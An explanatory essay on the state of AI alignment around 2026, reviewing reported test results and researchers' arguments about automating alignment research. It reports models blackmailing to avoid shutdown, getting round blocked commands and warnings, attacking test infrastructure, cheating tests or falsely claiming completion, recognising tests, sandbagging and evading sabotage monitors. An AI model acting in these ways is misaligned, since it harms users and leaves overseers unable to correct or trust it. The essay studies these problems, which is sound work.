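Several models of early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Developers call this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic nearly eliminated it with fairly simple changes to its training, including examples of good behaviour to imitate and new tasks for reinforcement learning. The rate in Anthropic's tests was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards.

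That result covers only the scenarios Anthropic tested. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues described scenarios in which leading models still sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

The most detailed before-and-after figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
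| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the test's own infrastructure when a hacking task was too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These are large improvements, and Astra did not simply memorise the tests. OpenAI wrote the tests on blocked commands and warnings after Astra had finished training. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but did not train Astra on traps like the one in the hacking test. This is reasonably good evidence that training against misbehaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Instructions can also help a lot without any retraining. In the office figures, the rules on asking first cut Sol's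 rate by more than half.

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke misbehaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work. For a better estimate, the company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. The more serious kinds of misbehaviour were already rare in this setting, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for them than Sol did.

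A test that finds no misbehavior also can't rule out a low rate of it. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean many incidents a day at a company running tens of thousands of agents.

Models also still misbehave when they can't do a task, and some of a research agent's tasks will be impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite two system cards from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

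A developer can only train away misaligned behaviour that it detects. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in its hacking tests. After that summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

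### Whether models behave well because they recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would during real work. Developers look for signs of this awareness by searching the model's writing for remarks about tests, or by using probes, which detect patterns in its internal activity.

The two methods can give very different rates. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate was about 1% based on its remarks and 29% based on probes. A low rate of remarks in other models is therefore not very reassuring. In figures Lermen collected from Anthropic's publications, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each remarked in about 9% of automated audits that they might be in a test, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 1%.

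An increase in remarks about being tested can also mislead, because it may not reflect a large change in how a model reasons about tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Opus 4.6 in one audit. Anthropic attributed the increase more to the model refusing more often, and wording its refusals differently, than to such a change.

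Transformer, a publication about AI, describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of evaluation. In at least half of the runs of the hacking test, Astra reasoned in writing about how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", a term for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task. Metagaming is harmless on its own, but a model has to do it to get around a safeguard deliberately. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in what models write.

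The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more this distorts the results. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 29% of tests, its rate of misbehaviour outside those tests is about 1.4 times the rate measured across all tests, and if it recognises 95%, the rate is 20 times as high as measured.

Astra recognised the hacking test in half of the runs, but that alone could not explain its score. If Astra had attacked as often as Sol in the other half, its overall attack rate would have been about 28%, not zero. For recognition to explain the whole improvement, Astra would also have to have silently recognised the test in nearly all of the remaining runs. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

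Experiments on earlier models suggest that the effect is real but fairly small. Suppressing the signs of recognition in Mythos Preview made its behaviour modestly worse. Leike reports that Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, and that the finished model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. He concludes that recognising tests explains only a minor part of Anthropic's progress.

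This is weaker evidence about Astra, because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what its written reasoning shows and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI told it to, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but OpenAI would have more trouble noticing if it were not.

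### Why alignment research may fall behind

Automating research could make the problem less tractable if it sped up capabilities work more than alignment work. Lermen expects this because capabilities research has clear scores. On one benchmark of real software repairs, for example, the best public models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% in early 2026. An agent can change a training method, run a benchmark like this and keep the changes that raise the score. Developers can also use such scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

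Alignment researchers want systems that don't deceive people, don't seek power and accept correction. These properties are hard to define and even harder to score. Lermen notes some exceptions, such as a benchmark for one method in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But researchers also have to decide what to aim for, such as how a system should behave when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

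A model can sometimes fake high performance on capability tests, although Lermen thinks it cannot. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions, but evaluators can expose this kind of cheating with new questions. A high score on an honesty test is harder to interpret, because a dishonest model that knew what the testers wanted could also have produced it.

The difference in speed could be large. Suppose that people still had to do 10% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, and agents did the rest instantly. Capability research would become ten times as fast, but alignment research only two and a half times as fast. A company that had kept the two advancing at the same pace would then have to quadruple its effort on alignment, relative to capabilities, to keep doing so. Governments could encourage this with tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing for safety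 research, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

Nobody has measured those shares. Leike thinks alignment researchers spend only a very small part of their time on decisions that require research taste. If so, most alignment research could speed up as well.

### Having AI do the alignment research

Leike's answer to the asymmetry is to automate alignment research too. People would only have to build a system that was as good as they are at alignment research and that they could trust to do it. That system would then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Leike argues that people could understand its work because it would be working at a human level in their own field. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that checking work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

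Some alignment research can already be scored, including work on the weak-to-strong problem, where agents beat two researchers. Anthropic also uses automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. To make up for agents' poor judgement, Leike suggests letting them try many ideas and then replicate the interesting results several times.

Calculating the weak-to-strong score required knowing the correct labels. Nobody would have those labels when supervising a system more capable than themselves, which is the problem the researchers ultimately care about. The score doesn't measure whether a method that works on the small problem would also work on the real one, so someone has to judge that.

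Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this "fuzzy", because they have no clear standard of success and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is consistently wrong, since checking work is no easier than producing it if the reviewer shares the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "ether", although they had little evidence for it.

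Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending much of 2025 on them. But he thinks agents could do a great deal of alignment research without mastering these tasks.

A reader of his essay reasonably objected that judgement is not a separate stage of research. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention. Even if these choices take little time, reviewers can't check them all, and similar models will tend to make the same mistakes. This matters more when the research produces a conclusion, especially that the next model is safe, than when it produces something people can test directly, such as a monitor that they can try on planted sabotage.

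Automated alignment research is therefore a good reply to the claim that alignment work will not speed up. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that people won't know whether the work has succeeded, which they would need to know before handing research over to each new generation of AI systems.

Hubinger supports the plan but does not want to depend on it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hardest parts themselves:

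- These parts may become urgent while alignment research still needs a lot of human work.
- Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them.
- People who have never worked on these problems would struggle to judge how well agents were doing.
- A race between companies might leave too little time for agents to find the answers.

### Using AI to check AI

If people can't read most of the agents' work, they need AI reviewers they have reason to trust. Adding another AI to check the reviewer doesn't solve this, because they would need a reason to trust that one too. Lermen points out that a reliable AI reviewer is itself a goal of alignment research, which makes the plan look circular.

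People can check automated reviewers without having to trust them by testing them on cases where the answer is already known. For example, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes to its software, after people had identified which changes caused incidents on its Claude website. It found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they did any damage.

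Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests for research. Non-experts could use AI to judge work in a field where experts know the right answer. Researchers could also give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Companies could run tests like these now to find out whether a method of checking helps people reach the right conclusion.

They become less useful once AI does research that no person can judge. Developers would then have to train reviewers on easier tasks and hope the skill carried over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of developers who want an agent to design good tests of honesty, so they train it to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

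Interpretability could provide a check that relies less on behaviour. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can be better at acting aligned during a test without being better at hiding from a probe that it is thinking about doing so. The probes that found silent recognition in Mythos Preview are an early example. If developers trained models to satisfy the probes, the models might learn to avoid whatever the probes detect, and the check could stop working.

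Developers can also prepare in case their checks have failed. In an approach called AI control, they assume that a model may be misaligned and try to make sabotaging their work as hard as possible. Hubinger expects this to work only up to some level of capability, but it could give people more time to use agents for alignment research.

The circularity therefore doesn't rule out using AI reviewers now, while people can still find out how often the reviewers are wrong. It could rule them out later, so the tests are worth doing early.

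### What to work on first

One view is that fixing today's models also prepares developers for later ones. Leike expects automated alignment researchers to emerge gradually, through small improvements to current models, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. Astra's results on unfamiliar tests support this view, as does the fact that developers have so far been able to learn from failures because none has been catastrophic.

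Hubinger worries that these successes could give false comfort. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, on which aligning AI might be as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder still. He places removing easily detected misbehaviour through training at the steam-engine end, and expects developers to succeed at it. But he thinks the evidence does not rule out a problem as hard as Apollo. The misaligned models that developers have caught were easy to catch, often because they wrote down what they intended to do.

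He is most concerned about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a business. This could reward gathering money and influence, and might produce a system that hid its aims to keep developers from changing them. Around the start of 2024, he gave this a 20% to 25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. In late 2025 he still found it the most worrying possibility, because developers had done little training of this kind.

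Over the same period, he lowered his estimate of a different danger, that learning to predict text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He had once put the chance at 5% to 10%, but cut it to between 1% and 5% as models kept growing without this happening. Experience with current models can therefore settle some questions about future ones, but only for kinds of training that developers have already used.

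Much of the research helps with both concerns. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes "model organisms", real models that researchers use to study misalignment in artificial settings, much as biologists use fruit flies. Hubinger wants to use them to study training on long-term goals before companies do much of it. Better monitors, probes and tests of reviewers would also make current models safer and prepare companies for more automated research.

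But money and political attention are limited, and people disagree about how to use them. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues for regulating automated research. Piper points out that AI companies plan to hand over so much research to AI that there will not be enough human attention to monitor it, even though people might have expected more human oversight of the next models after a summer of serious misbehaviour. Piper thinks the public would try to stop the companies if it knew about this plan.

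People who consider an intelligence explosion very unlikely have good reason to put current harms first. These harms already affect people, and developers can test whether a remedy works. In the funding example, if the expected harm from loss of control were 50 units instead of 1,000, preventing 1% of it would avert only 0.5 units, compared with 5 from work on current models. This view is reasonable for the superforecasters in METR's study, who thought every extreme event very unlikely, but not for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate.

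What companies will do without outside pressure also matters. Customers don't want an AI system that deletes their files or spends their money without permission, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. OpenAI now monitors all customer use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, even though this uses a lot of computing power. No company has a similar commercial reason to slow its own research while its rivals continue. Outside money and political attention would therefore probably achieve more if they went mainly to concerns about automated research, even though progress there is harder to measure.

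The main exception is misbehaviour that customers never see, such as a research agent falsifying safety test results. Commercial pressure would do little to prevent that.
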